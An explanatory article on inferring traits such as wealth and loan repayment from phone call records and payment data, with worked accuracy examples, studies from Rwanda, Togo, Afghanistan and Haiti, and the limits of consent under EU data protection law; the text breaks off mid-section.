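# Inferring sensitive traits from phone and payment records, and the limits of consent

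## What phone and payment records contain, and how a trait is predicted from them

Phone companies, banks, card firms and shops keep records of who called whom, where a phone was and what someone paid. These records are metadata, which is data about a communication or payment (who, when, where, how long, how much) without its content. Over roughly the past twenty years, researchers and companies have learned to use them to predict things people never stated, such as wealth, loan repayment, personality and illness. A characteristic predicted this way is an inferred trait.

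Phone records cover a large part of humanity. Jacques (2018), in *Mobile Phone Metadata for Development*, puts the number of mobile subscribers at about 4.7 billion. He writes that the research began with a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that put tracking software on the phones of people who had agreed to it. Only later did researchers go to the phone companies, which already held similar data on all their customers. This change matters because privacy law relies heavily on consent. Volunteers in the early project knew that researchers were studying their phones. A phone company's customer can decline to state her income, but that alone does not stop someone from estimating it from her calls.

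### The records and who holds them

A call detail record (CDR) is the entry a phone network keeps for each call or text. An invented one might look like this:

| Caller | Called number | Type | Start | Duration | Caller's tower | Called party's tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0470 555 012 | 0491 555 078 | Voice | 2026-03-12 21:47:05 | 312 s | 1187 | 0342 |

The row describes both people on the call, and the one who answered may be another company's customer. It does not record what they said. Operators follow no common format. The sample in *Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017) has extra fields that identify the SIM card and the handset, and it has rows for internet sessions as well as for calls and texts.

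The phone company keeps this record because it needs most of the contents to run the service. When someone dials, a switching centre checks the caller's identity and credit, locates the other phone and assigns the call a channel on a tower. The number, time and duration then go into the bill. The record also includes the tower, which gives a rough location, since a tower in a town covers an area between a few hundred metres and a few kilometres across. It gives that location only when the phone is in use, and for a long call it usually includes only the tower where the call started. Networks also track every switched-on phone, but only coarsely (the Paris region's nearly 10,000 towers make up just 32 tracking areas, according to Jacques), and they constantly overwrite that register. They archive call records because the records are used for billing.

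How long carriers keep call records depends on the country. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Retention of telephone toll records* (1986) requires carriers to keep the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of each toll call for 18 months. In June 2026, the government's online edition, eCFR's *Title 47*, still listed the part of the code that contains this rule. The European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002) instead requires operators to erase the data or make them anonymous once they are no longer needed to carry the call, though operators may use them for billing until the period for disputing or collecting the bill ends.

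A payment record is the entry a bank, card company or shop keeps for a purchase. Suppose the caller above goes out the next morning:

| Account | Date and time | Amount | Merchant | Category code | Terminal | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card ending 4417 | 2026-03-13 08:12 | €23.60 | Linden Pharmacy | 5912 | T-0093 | Debit purchase |

The category code is a four-digit number that card companies assign to each merchant by line of business; 5912 stands for pharmacies. The row does not show what the customer bought there.

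Several firms end up with a record of the same card payment. Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, follows a card payment through the Mastercard network. The shop sends the card details to the cardholder's bank, which checks that the account is valid and has the money, and both ends log the exchange. The shop's bank then passes the transaction to the network, which sorts it and sends the details on to the cardholder's bank, and the banks settle the payment. Without the details, the cardholder's bank could not debit the right account or handle a dispute. Even a refused payment leaves a record at the bank, which uses it to detect fraud. The U.S. Code's *Documentation of transfers* also requires banks to document the amount, date, type, account, other party and terminal of an electronic transfer, and to repeat this in periodic statements.

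How much such a record reveals depends on who holds it. A bank's records show the shop and the sum, while the shop's till data list the products. Baker and Kueng (2021), in *Household Financial Transaction Data*, note that payment apps and budgeting apps also hold transaction records. Budgeting apps often collect the most, because their users link accounts from several banks. Baker and Kueng also point to an advantage over surveys, which is that a researcher can search last year's transactions to answer a question no one had thought of at the time, but can't go back and ask last year's respondents.

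### From records to a prediction

A phone company with two million customers might want to know which of them are unemployed. Its records don't list employment status, but the company can predict it in four steps.

A company that wants to predict a trait from its records first measures the trait in a training sample, a small group of people whose answers it can get. It might ring a thousand customers and ask. These independently measured answers are called the ground truth. They can also come from an official register. *Mobile Communication Signatures of Unemployment* (2016), for instance, combined a month of one operator's call records with records from an unemployment benefit programme. A lender can wait and see who repays. The choice of source matters because the model learns to predict the recorded answers, including any errors in them. If people misreport their job status to an interviewer,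 the model learns to predict what they reported.

Next the company turns each person's records into numbers called features. In *bandicoot* (2016), de Montjoye, Rocher and Pentland present free software that computes more than 1,442 features from ordinary phone records. In their example, someone makes five calls averaging 28 seconds in one week, two averaging 134 seconds in the next, and three averaging 51 seconds in the third. The software computes two features from these calls, the mean of the three weekly averages (71 seconds) and their standard deviation (about 45.5 seconds), which measures how much they vary from week to week.

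Other features describe whom a person contacts and where. One is the entropy of contacts, which is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all contacts, where *p* is the share of the person's calls that goes to each contact. It is 0 for a person who calls only one number and about 2.3 for a person who divides calls evenly among ten. *D4D-Senegal* (2014), which describes phone data released for a research competition, includes this measure, along with the variety of places a person calls from and the time between calls. Entropy can also be computed from payment records, for example by using the share of spending that goes to each category of shop.

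One weakness is that the features describe a SIM card, which does not always correspond to one person. Many people have two cards. In poorer countries, households often share one, and Jacques cites 2009 figures for Senegal of 57 subscriptions per 100 people but phones in 87% of households. When a card is shared, the model matches several people's combined habits to one person's answer.

The third step is to fit a model, which means finding a formula that takes the features and returns something close to the ground truth. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

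score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here each *x* is a feature, and the computer chooses the weights *b* so that the scores match the known answers as closely as possible. With 1,442 features and a thousand people, some features will line up with unemployment by chance. Researchers therefore hold back part of the sample, fit the formula on the rest, and test it on the people they held back. Accuracy on those people is the figure to look for in any study of this kind. The method doesn't require a theory of why unemployed people use their phones differently, and the weights don't explain it.

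Then the company applies the formula to everyone else. This step takes little computing time. De Montjoye and colleagues report that one machine can compute the features for a million users in under nine hours, or 39 hours if they include features describing a person's social network. They call the ability to predict the demographics of millions from a small training set "tremendously valuable". In the example, the company asked a thousand customers about their work and now has an estimate for the other 1,999,000.

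### What the accuracy figures mean

Studies of quantities, such as income, usually report a correlation. Pearson's *r* measures how closely predicted and true values move together:

*r* = covariance(predicted, true) / (standard deviation of predicted × standard deviation of true)

The correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear link and 1 a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variation in the true values that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains, so an *r* of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The Greek letter ρ usually marks the version that compares people's ranks instead of their values, which is less affected by a few very rich people.

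Researchers usually score predictions of yes-or-no traits by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. Suppose a model predicting unemployment gives two unemployed people scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three employed people scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. It ranks the unemployed person higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Published models of wealth and loan repayment fall between the two, with varying scores.

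Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged person really has the trait. That depends on how common the trait is. Of 1,000 customers, let 50 be out of work, and let the model catch 80% of them and correctly clear 80% of the rest:

| | Out of work | In work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Cleared | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model flags 230 people, of whom 40, roughly 17%, are out of work. If half of the customers were out of work, 80% of the same model's flags would be correct. Its AUC would be the same either way.

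A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer people in work but misses more of those out of work. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this model has an AUC of about 0.88, and the company could raise the cut-off until it wrongly flagged only 2% of those in work. It would then flag about 18 people correctly and 19 wrongly, and miss 32 of the 50 out of work.

Whether 17% is good depends on the use. About 5% of all customers are out of work, so an advertiser of job-training courses more than triples its hit rate by using the list instead of picking customers at random, and it loses little by showing the ad to people with jobs. A lender that turns away everyone on the list would reject 190 people with jobs. I would therefore be wary of the common reactions that the prediction is useless or that the company "knows" who is unemployed.

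### Identity, stated facts and predicted facts

A record can reveal who someone is, a fact they stated, or a fact someone else predicted about them. Protecting against one of these disclosures often does nothing to prevent the others.

Companies try to remove identity from these records more often than anything else. In the phone data behind *Mobile Money* (2018), the operator had replaced every phone number with an encrypted code. Each customer kept the same code, so the researchers could match that customer's records across datasets. Such data are called pseudonymised because the names are gone but each person's rows stay linked. Researchers need that link to compute features, such as an average over one person's calls. It also leaves a trail of times and places, which *Sanitization of Call Detail Records via Differentially-private Summaries* (2014) compares to a fingerprint. In some datasets,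 a few known points are enough to single out most people.

Stated facts are those the customer filled in, such as the age and gender on a phone contract. Predicted facts can appear beside them in a spreadsheet, and the two columns may look identical. Baker and Kueng note that some financial firms have their customers' own answers on gender and age, while others estimate them from account activity.

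Some facts can be inferred without training a model. For example, regular pay deposits indicate that someone has a job. *Sanitization of Call Detail Records* cites the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, which lists things that a person's movements alone can reveal, including attendance at a particular church and a visit to an abortion clinic.

Removing names from the records doesn't prevent this, and neither does a customer leaving the employment question blank. A company can still score customer 8f3a as probably out of work and send that customer a different offer.

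### What consent means in data protection

In data protection, consent is agreement to a stated use of one's data. It can be opt-in, where the company may not start until the person says yes, or opt-out, where it may go ahead until the person says no. The European Union's directive on electronic communications contains both. A company needs someone's agreement before sending them marketing by e-mail, which is opt-in. The rule is opt-out if the company got the address by selling that person something. It may then advertise its own similar products, provided it offers an easy and free way to refuse when it collects the address and in every message.

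The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sets a high bar for consent. The person must give it freely, and it must be specific, informed and unambiguous, as IAPP's *The GDPR's Six Legal Bases for Data Processing* summarises the rule. Yet the GDPR does not make consent a general condition for using personal data. Its article on the *Lawfulness of processing* asks only that "at least one" of six grounds apply. The EDPB's *Process personal data lawfully*, guidance from the board of European privacy regulators, lists them:

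- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- a task in the public interest
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- the organisation's legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests or rights override them

A phone company can rely on its contract with the customer to connect and bill a call, and a bank can rely on legal obligation to keep records that a statute requires. Legitimate interests is the most flexible of the six grounds, because the organisation itself first judges whether its interests outweigh the customer's. The organisation must choose a ground and tell the customer which one by the time it collects the data, but much processing goes ahead without anyone asking the customer's permission.

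Phone records get somewhat more protection than this. Under the directive, an operator needs a customer's prior consent to use call data to market communications services or to provide services beyond carrying and billing calls, and the customer can withdraw that consent at any time. The requirement no longer applies once the data are anonymous, so its reach depends heavily on what counts as anonymous. It also binds only communications providers. A supermarket that wants to sort its loyalty-card customers by predicted income can choose among the six grounds, and it will consider legitimate interests before consent. The question of how far it can rely on legitimate interests when the predicted trait is an illness or a religion has gone to the EU's highest court.

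## Wealth predicted from call records and checked against household surveys

Many governments in poor countries don't know which of their citizens are poorest, because few people there earn wages that a tax office can track. They could find out with a national household survey, but one typically costs more than a million dollars and takes a year or more. Angola held no census between 1970 and 2014. Phone companies already hold up-to-date records on much of the population. In 2015, *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, by Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, tested whether such records could provide the missing information in Rwanda, and much of the later work uses the same method.

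### The Rwanda study

In the summer of 2009, interviewers from the Kigali Institute of Science and Technology called a random sample of active numbers on Rwanda's largest phone network, which had about 90% of the market. They tried each number up to three times and reached roughly 61%. Of the people who answered, 97% agreed to take part in return for about a dollar and gave oral permission for the researchers to link their answers to their phone records. The final sample was 856 people.

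The interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes, which is too short to measure spending properly, so it covered household assets and housing instead, such as whether the home had electricity, a fridge or a television. The researchers combined each person's answers into a single number, a wealth index, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most from person to person. The index captured 26% of the variation in the answers, so the ground truth is itself a rough summary of how well off somebody is.

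The researchers wrote a program that turns call records into features by chaining simple operations that filter the calls, group them, pick out a field and summarise it. One chain gives the week-to-week variation in the average length of calls made during working hours. The program produced 5,088 features, about six times the number of people surveyed.

With so many features, chance matches are a serious problem. The elastic net, the method the researchers used, limits them by charging for every weight. The computer looks for the weights *b* that make this total as small as possible, where the sum Σ runs over all the features:

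total = squared errors + *λ* × Σ [*α* *b*² + (1 − *α*) |*b*|]

The |*b*| term penalizes each weight in proportion to its size, even when the weight is tiny, so a feature that barely improves the fit gets a weight of exactly zero. The *b*² term penalizes small weights very little and large ones heavily, which spreads the weight across near-identical features instead of concentrating it on one. *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *α* sets the mix of the two terms. To choose them, the researchers split the sample into five parts, fitted the formula on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They kept the setting that predicted best, which left 101 features in the formula.

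Predicted and actual wealth correlated at *r* = 0.68 among people whose data was not used to fit the model. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the model's setting by its score on those same people.

A regression on five intuitive features (the number of calls, texts, international calls and contacts, and the distance travelled) explained only 20% of the variation in wealth. The whole model explained 46%, and the best single feature of the 5,088 explained 39%. That feature measures how evenly a subscriber's contacts spread their texts over the days of the week, giving more weight to frequent contacts. The texting habits of a subscriber's contacts thus predicted wealth better than the five features of the subscriber's own phone use. Blumenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone could have foreseen this, or that the same feature would work as well in another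 country.

The same procedure can predict the answer to a single survey question, with mixed results. The AUC was 0.88 for owning a fridge, 0.85 for having electricity, 0.84 for owning a television and 0.67 for owning a motorcycle, but for some questions it was 0.50, no better than guessing. It was 0.81 for identifying the poorest quarter of the sample and 0.72 for the poorest 5%, the people an aid agency might most want to find. The researchers note that the method works poorly for subjects that people won't discuss with a stranger on the phone, since it needs their answers as ground truth.

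The researchers then applied the formula to the rest of the network, whose records the operator had supplied with codes in place of phone numbers. They predicted the wealth of about 1.5 million people, in addition to the 856 who had agreed to have their survey answers linked to their call records. The phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks.

### Why districts come out better than people

No one had measured the wealth of those 1.5 million people, so the researchers checked the predictions by district. They took the tower each phone used most often in the evening and at night as the subscriber's home location, and averaged the predictions for each of Rwanda's 30 districts. Then they compared these averages with a government survey of 12,792 households from 2010 and 2011. The correlation was 0.92 for wealth and 0.93 for the share of homes with electricity.

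These figures are much higher than 0.68, mainly because averaging cancels errors. A district has around 50,000 subscribers. If the model's errors for them are independent, the error in the district's average is more than 200 times smaller than the typical error for one person, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Averaging doesn't remove errors that a whole district shares. Towns and countryside also differ starkly in Rwanda, so a model can score well largely by telling them apart. Across all villages the correlation was 0.79, but it was 0.64 among urban villages alone and 0.50 among rural ones. Part of that drop arises because the survey's organisers shift each village's published coordinates by up to several kilometres to protect the households.

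A district-level correlation is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model predicts individual wealth. A model that gave everyone their district's true average wealth score would have a correlation of 1 across districts, but could not distinguish a shopkeeper from the labourer next door.

For individuals, the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth is 0.68. Its square is 0.46, so the predictions leave slightly more than half of the variation in wealth unexplained. If wealth and predictions both follow bell curves, a person whom the model places in the middle has about a one in three chance of belonging to either the poorest 23% or the richest 23%. The gap between regional and individual correlations is even wider in Togo. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.92 for the country's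 prefectures and 0.46 for individual subscribers.

The phone estimates from 2009 still matched the 2010 distribution of wealth better than the government's previous survey, from 2007–08, did. But the Rwandan map goes down to clusters of 5 to 15 subscribers, and no other data existed to check it at that scale. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in their review, *Poverty Mapping*, that a map's real resolution is the finest scale at which its predictions remain accurate, however fine the data behind it.

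### Four more countries

Rwanda turned out to be a favourable case. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, ran the same analysis in four countries, each time linking survey answers to phone records with the respondents' consent. They computed about 2,000 features per person, trained three kinds of model and reported the best one's accuracy on people it had not seen. They write the correlation as ρ, but it is the ordinary Pearson kind, so the figures compare with Rwanda's 0.68. For an index of household assets they found:

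| Country | People | Who was in the sample | ρ for assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | 4,345 | Whole country | 0.59 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | Whole country | 0.44 |
| Malawi | 5,469 | Five largest cities | 0.42 |
| Afghanistan | 528 | Rural households in one province | 0.20 |

Assets were among the easiest things to predict. The ranges across the four countries for other outcomes were:

| Outcome | Lowest ρ | Highest ρ |
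|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional poverty | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Consumption | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Household size | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The models had essentially no ability to predict income. For mental health, the best of the four results explains only about 5% of the variation. Aiken and colleagues interpret this to mean that phone records reflect lasting circumstances better than temporary ones. That fits the gap between the results for assets, which a household builds up over years, and for income, which can change from week to week for a farmer or street trader. Surveys also measure irregular income badly, and a model cannot predict answers that are mostly noise, so the near-zero result may be due as much to the survey question as to the phone records.

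The Afghan and Malawian results look worse partly because of who was in the sample. A correlation compares a model's errors with the differences between people, so the same errors lower it more when people are more alike. In the Rwandan result, *r* was 0.68 and errors made up 54% of the variation in wealth. If the errors stayed the same but the group's wealth had a standard deviation one fifth smaller, the total variation would fall to 64% of what it was, errors would make up 54 of those 64 points, and *r* would drop to 0.40, even though the model guessed each person's wealth just as accurately. Aiken and colleagues tested this within the two national samples. The models' correlations were 0.44 to 0.60 for the whole country, 0.33 to 0.51 for city dwellers alone and 0.32 to 0.37 for rural people alone.

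Most of the predictive power comes from ordinary call records. In predicting assets, models using only call data scored between 0.11 and 0.52, and models using only movement between towers scored between 0.05 and 0.52, compared with 0.14 to 0.59 for models using all the data. Mobile money (payments made through the phone account) reached at most 0.33, airtime top-ups 0.32 and internet use 0.14. A company that deleted its customers' mobile money and internet records but kept the call log would therefore lose little of its ability to guess who is poor.

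The evidence on location is less consistent. In the earlier Togo study, features that described only where people placed their calls had a correlation of 0.42 with consumption, nearly as high as the 0.46 for all features. In the four-country paper, the correlation for a separate category of location data never exceeded 0.14. Presumably the two papers define the categories differently.

Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed, then more slowly, and was still rising at around 4,500. The Rwandan sample was in the range where accuracy rises quickly, and Blumenstock and colleagues noticed at the time that more interviews would have helped. A phone company with five million customers would need to survey roughly 2,000 of them, or 0.04%, to make most of the predictions it could ever make about the rest.

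### Choosing who gets aid

Togo used such scores to decide who received money. In April 2020, weeks after the country's first Covid cases, the government launched Novissi, a cash programme that paid people roughly $10 every two weeks through their phones. The government had no register of poor households, so it began with informal workers around the capital, identified by the occupation on the voter roll. To extend the programme to the rural poor, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly and with Aiken and colleagues, who designed a two-step selection. They first used wealth estimates from satellite images to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. Within those cantons, a model scored phone subscribers using their phone records, and the budget covered the 29% of registrants it ranked poorest.

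The researchers trained this model on a phone survey of 8,915 subscribers. As in Rwanda, a phone interview could not measure consumption, so they trained the model to predict the result of a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's consumption from a short list of facts about its members and belongings. The formula explains about 48% of the variation in consumption, and the phone model's scores correlated with the formula's estimates at 0.41.

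Aiken and colleagues judged the method by comparing its exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% it leaves out, with that of other methods. They did this for the actual rural programme and for a hypothetical national one, for which an earlier in-person survey had measured consumption directly.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
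| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Asset index | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

The last three rows need a registry with facts about every household, which Togo did not have. The paper reports that the phone model cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21% compared with geographic targeting and raised them by 9 to 35% compared with registry methods. These are relative changes, so the 21% is a fall from 67% to 53%, or 14 percentage points. The comparison also unfairly favors the means test, because the researchers calibrated it on the same survey they used to judge it, and its accuracy would decline over time in real use.

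For the rural programme, the phone model improved on the alternatives available to the government in 2020. It still missed more than half of the poorest people, and because the number of places was fixed, a place went to someone better off for each person missed. In the national simulation, the model did only two points better than targeting the poorest cantons, and the much cruder rule of paying agricultural workers first slightly outperformed it, with errors of 48%. Aiken and colleagues also checked whether the model wrongly excluded women or particular ethnic groups more often than others, and found no large differences.

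These error rates cover only people with phones. In the 2018–19 survey, 65% of Togolese adults owned one. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women did. Households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, against $2.56 for those that gave one, so the people the model could not score were poorer than those it scored. Applicants also needed a voter card, had to hear about the programme, and had to get through a registration menu. Registering took four attempts on average, and 28% of those who tried never completed it. More than a quarter of the registrations came from SIM cards with no recent outgoing calls or texts, so the model had no data to score.

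*Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023) tests whether phone records could have identified the "ultra-poor" families chosen by an anti-poverty programme in Balkh province, Afghanistan. The programme had selected them through village wealth rankings followed by home visits. For 535 households with matching phone records, the phone model had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for an asset index and 0.71 for measured consumption. The three methods made largely different mistakes, and combining them raised the AUC to 0.78.

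The researchers then added the households without phones. If the programme served those families first and used the scores for the rest, the AUC stayed at 0.68. If it served them last, the AUC fell to 0.51, barely better than choosing at random. Serving them first might work once in an emergency, but as a standing rule it would reward people for hiding their phones or giving them up.

The method's main attraction is its low cost, which depends partly on how consent is obtained. Aiken and colleagues estimate that a village ranking costs $2.20 per household screened and a proxy means test $4.00, while screening by phone records costs almost nothing. But the last estimate assumes that the programme contacts nobody. Asking each household in person for permission to use its records would bring the cost close to that of the means test, though asking by phone would still leave considerable savings.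 In the study itself, 99% of the households with a phone gave their numbers and agreed to the use of their records.

### How the models age

A model that predicts wealth from phone use reflects how the two were related when it was trained. Its predictions become less accurate as people grow richer or poorer and change how they use their phones.

The best measurements of this drift come from means tests built on household surveys, for which researchers have many years of data. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) followed such tests in four African countries over ten years. With fresh data, inclusion and exclusion errors averaged 42.4%, and they grew by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically update every five to eight years, by which time the errors are roughly 20 to 32% larger than at the start. About three quarters of this growth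 came from outdated household data, and a quarter from changes in how that data relates to poverty. The researchers recommend refreshing both the data and the formula every one to three years. When they extended the work to six countries, errors grew at a similar rate, by 1.5 to 1.9 points a year.

*Shooting a Moving Target* (2024), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, used data on Colombian households from before, during and after the 2020 economic crisis. It found that updating the data behind a means test did not improve social welfare there.

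Phone records should have an advantage, because predictions become less accurate mostly when the data are old, and the phone company collects new data every day. There is little evidence so far. In Togo, using a model and phone records about 18 months old lowered the share of truly poor people among those selected by 5 to 7 percentage points, which would have eliminated most of the gain over geographic targeting. Using current records with the old model recovered some of the loss. A fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

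Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, linked a 2018 household survey in Haiti to phone records and reached 505 of the same people by phone in 2021. For the 2018 analysis, after consulting their ethics board, they also used the records of people whose lines had been dead for more than six months and who therefore couldn't be asked. The predictions of a model trained on the 2018 data had a correlation with wealth of 0.44 in 2018 and 0.37 when the researchers applied the model to the later data. Their abstract attributes the drop to the model's age and says a newly trained model does better, but their results table gives the newly trained model a correlation of only 0.32.

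With 505 people, the gap between 0.37 and 0.32 may be due to chance. But the comparison gives no evidence that retraining would have restored the accuracy of 2018, and it suggests that wealth had become harder to predict from phone records. The pandemic had disrupted people's routines in the meantime. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues also propose the spread of apps such as WhatsApp as a cause, since the phone company's call log doesn't record calls and messages made through them. If they are right, a new survey would not recover the lost signal.

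## Loan repayment predicted from phone use

A lender cares less about how rich an applicant is than about whether she will repay. It can find out without a survey by lending the money and waiting, but it then learns only about the people it lent to. Economists call this the missing-labels problem, where a label is the known answer for one person in a training sample.

### What a lender never finds out

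Missing labels do more damage than a small sample would. Suppose a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories and scores them, has graded 1,000 applicants, and suppose someone could see how each of them would behave with a loan:

| Bureau grade | Applicants | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| Fair | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Poor | 300 | 90 | 210 |

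If the lender accepts everybody, the bureau's grade has an AUC of 0.72, counting ties as half. If it rejects everyone with the poor grade, only 700 people have a repayment record, and the grade's AUC among them is 0.59. The AUC is lower because the lender has already used the grade to remove the riskiest people, not because the grade has become less accurate. Anyone who compares the grade with a phone-based score on these 700 people will therefore underrate the bureau. They also can't tell whether the phone score would have identified the 210 people with the poor grade who would have repaid, and finding such people is the main reason to want a new score.

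Björkegren and Grissen (2019), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, reduced the problem by studying a lender that did little to screen for risk. The lender was a phone company in a middle-income South American country where 89% of households had a mobile phone and 34% of adults had a bank account. It wanted to move customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, a form of credit worth about $30 here, and to learn which customers would pay. It therefore invited people with good, bad and no credit histories, as long as they used their phones enough, and 7,068 accepted. The company cut off service to the 11% who fell more than 15 days behind and reported their debts to the credit bureau.

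The sample was broad: 26% had perfect bureau scores, 41% had scores close to the worst possible, and 15% had no file. The missing-labels problem is therefore much smaller here than in most credit data. It remains because the researchers never obtained the company's selection rule or any data on the customers it passed over, and the sample contains only people who accepted the offer. While the data were being collected, Grissen also worked for Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, the credit-scoring firm that brought in the phone company.

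### Phone records against the credit bureau

The researchers used only calls and texts from before each customer switched plans, typically 16 weeks of them. They criticize an earlier study, *MobiScore* (2015) by San Pedro, Proserpio and Oliver, for using calls made after the default. That study used 58 features of phone use to tell credit card holders who had recently defaulted from those who had repaid. Someone who has just defaulted may cut back on calls to save money, or stop answering unknown numbers, so the model may have picked up a consequence of the default rather than a warning of it. The card holders had also already passed a bureau check. The criticism seems right in that the design can't separate the two explanations, but it doesn't show that the same features would fail on earlier calls.

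Björkegren and Grissen computed about 5,500 features, looking for behaviour with a plausible link to paying bills, whereas Blumenstock and colleagues had generated theirs in Rwanda without regard to what they were predicting. Phone use that repeats monthly may point to a salary, for instance, and steady use may point to someone who budgets. Björkegren and Grissen expected such features to keep predicting repayment for longer than chance patterns would. No single feature predicted repayment strongly. The best had a correlation of only 0.16 with it, but the correlation for the bureau's summary score was just 0.07.

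They then combined the features in two standard kinds of model. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability, and a random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no splits. They also built a more cautious version of each, which compares only people who switched plans at about the same time. The AUCs were:

| Model | People with a bureau file (6,043) | People without one (1,025) | Everyone, tested on a later period |
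|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau data, regression | 0.57 | not possible | 0.55 |
| Bureau data, random forest | 0.51 | not possible | 0.51 |
| Phone data, regression | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Phone data, random forest | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Phone data, cautious regression | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Phone data, cautious random forests | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The phone models beat the bureau in every column, and they worked equally well for people with and without a credit file. The bureau is a weak benchmark, however. Its files were thin (only 31% of customers had two or more firms currently reporting on them), and published AUCs for ordinary credit scores in richer countries range from 0.50 to 0.79. The result for people without a file matters more, because they would otherwise have no score.

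To estimate the value to a lender, the researchers compared their phone model, the cautious random forests, with the best bureau model. If the company had accepted only the half of customers with bureau files whom each model ranked safest, 9.7% of those accepted would have defaulted under the bureau model and 8.3% under the phone model, which is 14 fewer defaults per 1,000 customers accepted. If it had applied the phone model's cut-off to people without a file, 6.6% of those accepted would have defaulted.

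The fifth of customers with the riskiest phone scores defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth with the safest scores. The average default rate was 11%, so at most 23% of the riskiest fifth defaulted, assuming the groups in between defaulted at least as often as the safest. At least three in four of the customers with the worst scores therefore paid their bills.

After the pilot, the phone company set up a scoring system with similar data and methods.

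### Keeping the score stable over time

Only the last column of the table resembles a lender's real position, because a lender must train a model on past customers and use it to predict future ones. In that column the ordinary phone models lose much of their advantage, and the regression's score falls from 0.76 to 0.60.

One cause is that the company moved customers over several weeks, and the share who paid varied from week to week for reasons common to everybody, such as the state of the economy. Phone habits also varied by week. A model trained on all the weeks together can therefore pick up from phone use when each customer switched, and use that to predict default. This works on held-back customers from the same weeks but not on next month's customers.

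The cautious regression removes this by giving each week its own starting level:

repayment = *a*(*w*) + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The term *a*(*w*) accounts for anything specific to week *w*, so the weights *b* reflect only differences between people who switched in the same week. A new applicant's week has no *a* yet, so the lender uses the average of past values, weighted by how many customers switched in each week. For the random forests, the researchers trained a separate forest on each period and averaged the predictions in the same way.

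The cautious models scored 0.59 and 0.64 on the later period and the ordinary models scored 0.60 and 0.63, so the cautious ones are no better at predicting the future. Their advantage is that their accuracy in testing is close to the accuracy the lender will get. The later test is rough, since it covers a single period and uses features built from half as much phone data. No lender faces the conditions that produced the headline figure of 0.76, and something near 0.6 is the fairer estimate for this company.

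The estimate is also for phone bills, which phone habits could predict better than they predict repayment of a cash loan. A customer who defaults on her phone bill loses her number, and heavy phone users might try harder to avoid that. Björkegren and Grissen checked for this and found that accuracy was similar among light and heavy users, and that the amount of phone use was almost unrelated to repayment. This evidence is reassuring but indirect. Later writers have been less careful. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes the outcome as microloan repayment and calls the method "directly portable" to East Africa.

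### Shoppers, app borrowers and call networks

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) covers 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships first and asks for payment within 14 days. The researchers predicted default from ten facts that any website can collect when a customer visits or registers, such as the type of device, the e-mail provider and the time of day. About 0.9% of customers with a bureau score defaulted. The rate was 1.8% for orders from Android devices and 1.1% for orders from Apple's mobile devices. It was 5.1% for customers who mistyped their own e-mail address, though about 95% of them still paid. One of the ten facts was whether the customer had blocked tracking of her device and of how she reached the site, so refusing to share those details also gave the model information about her.

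*Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (2020) covers an Indian app that lends to young salaried workers for up to 180 days. Applicants authorised the lender to use the data on their phones. The researchers separated general phone data, such as the installed apps and number of contacts, from patterns in the call log. Borrowers with a dating app were 30% more likely to default, and defaulters tended to concentrate their calls on fewer people.

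The AUCs in these two studies compare with the phone company's as follows:

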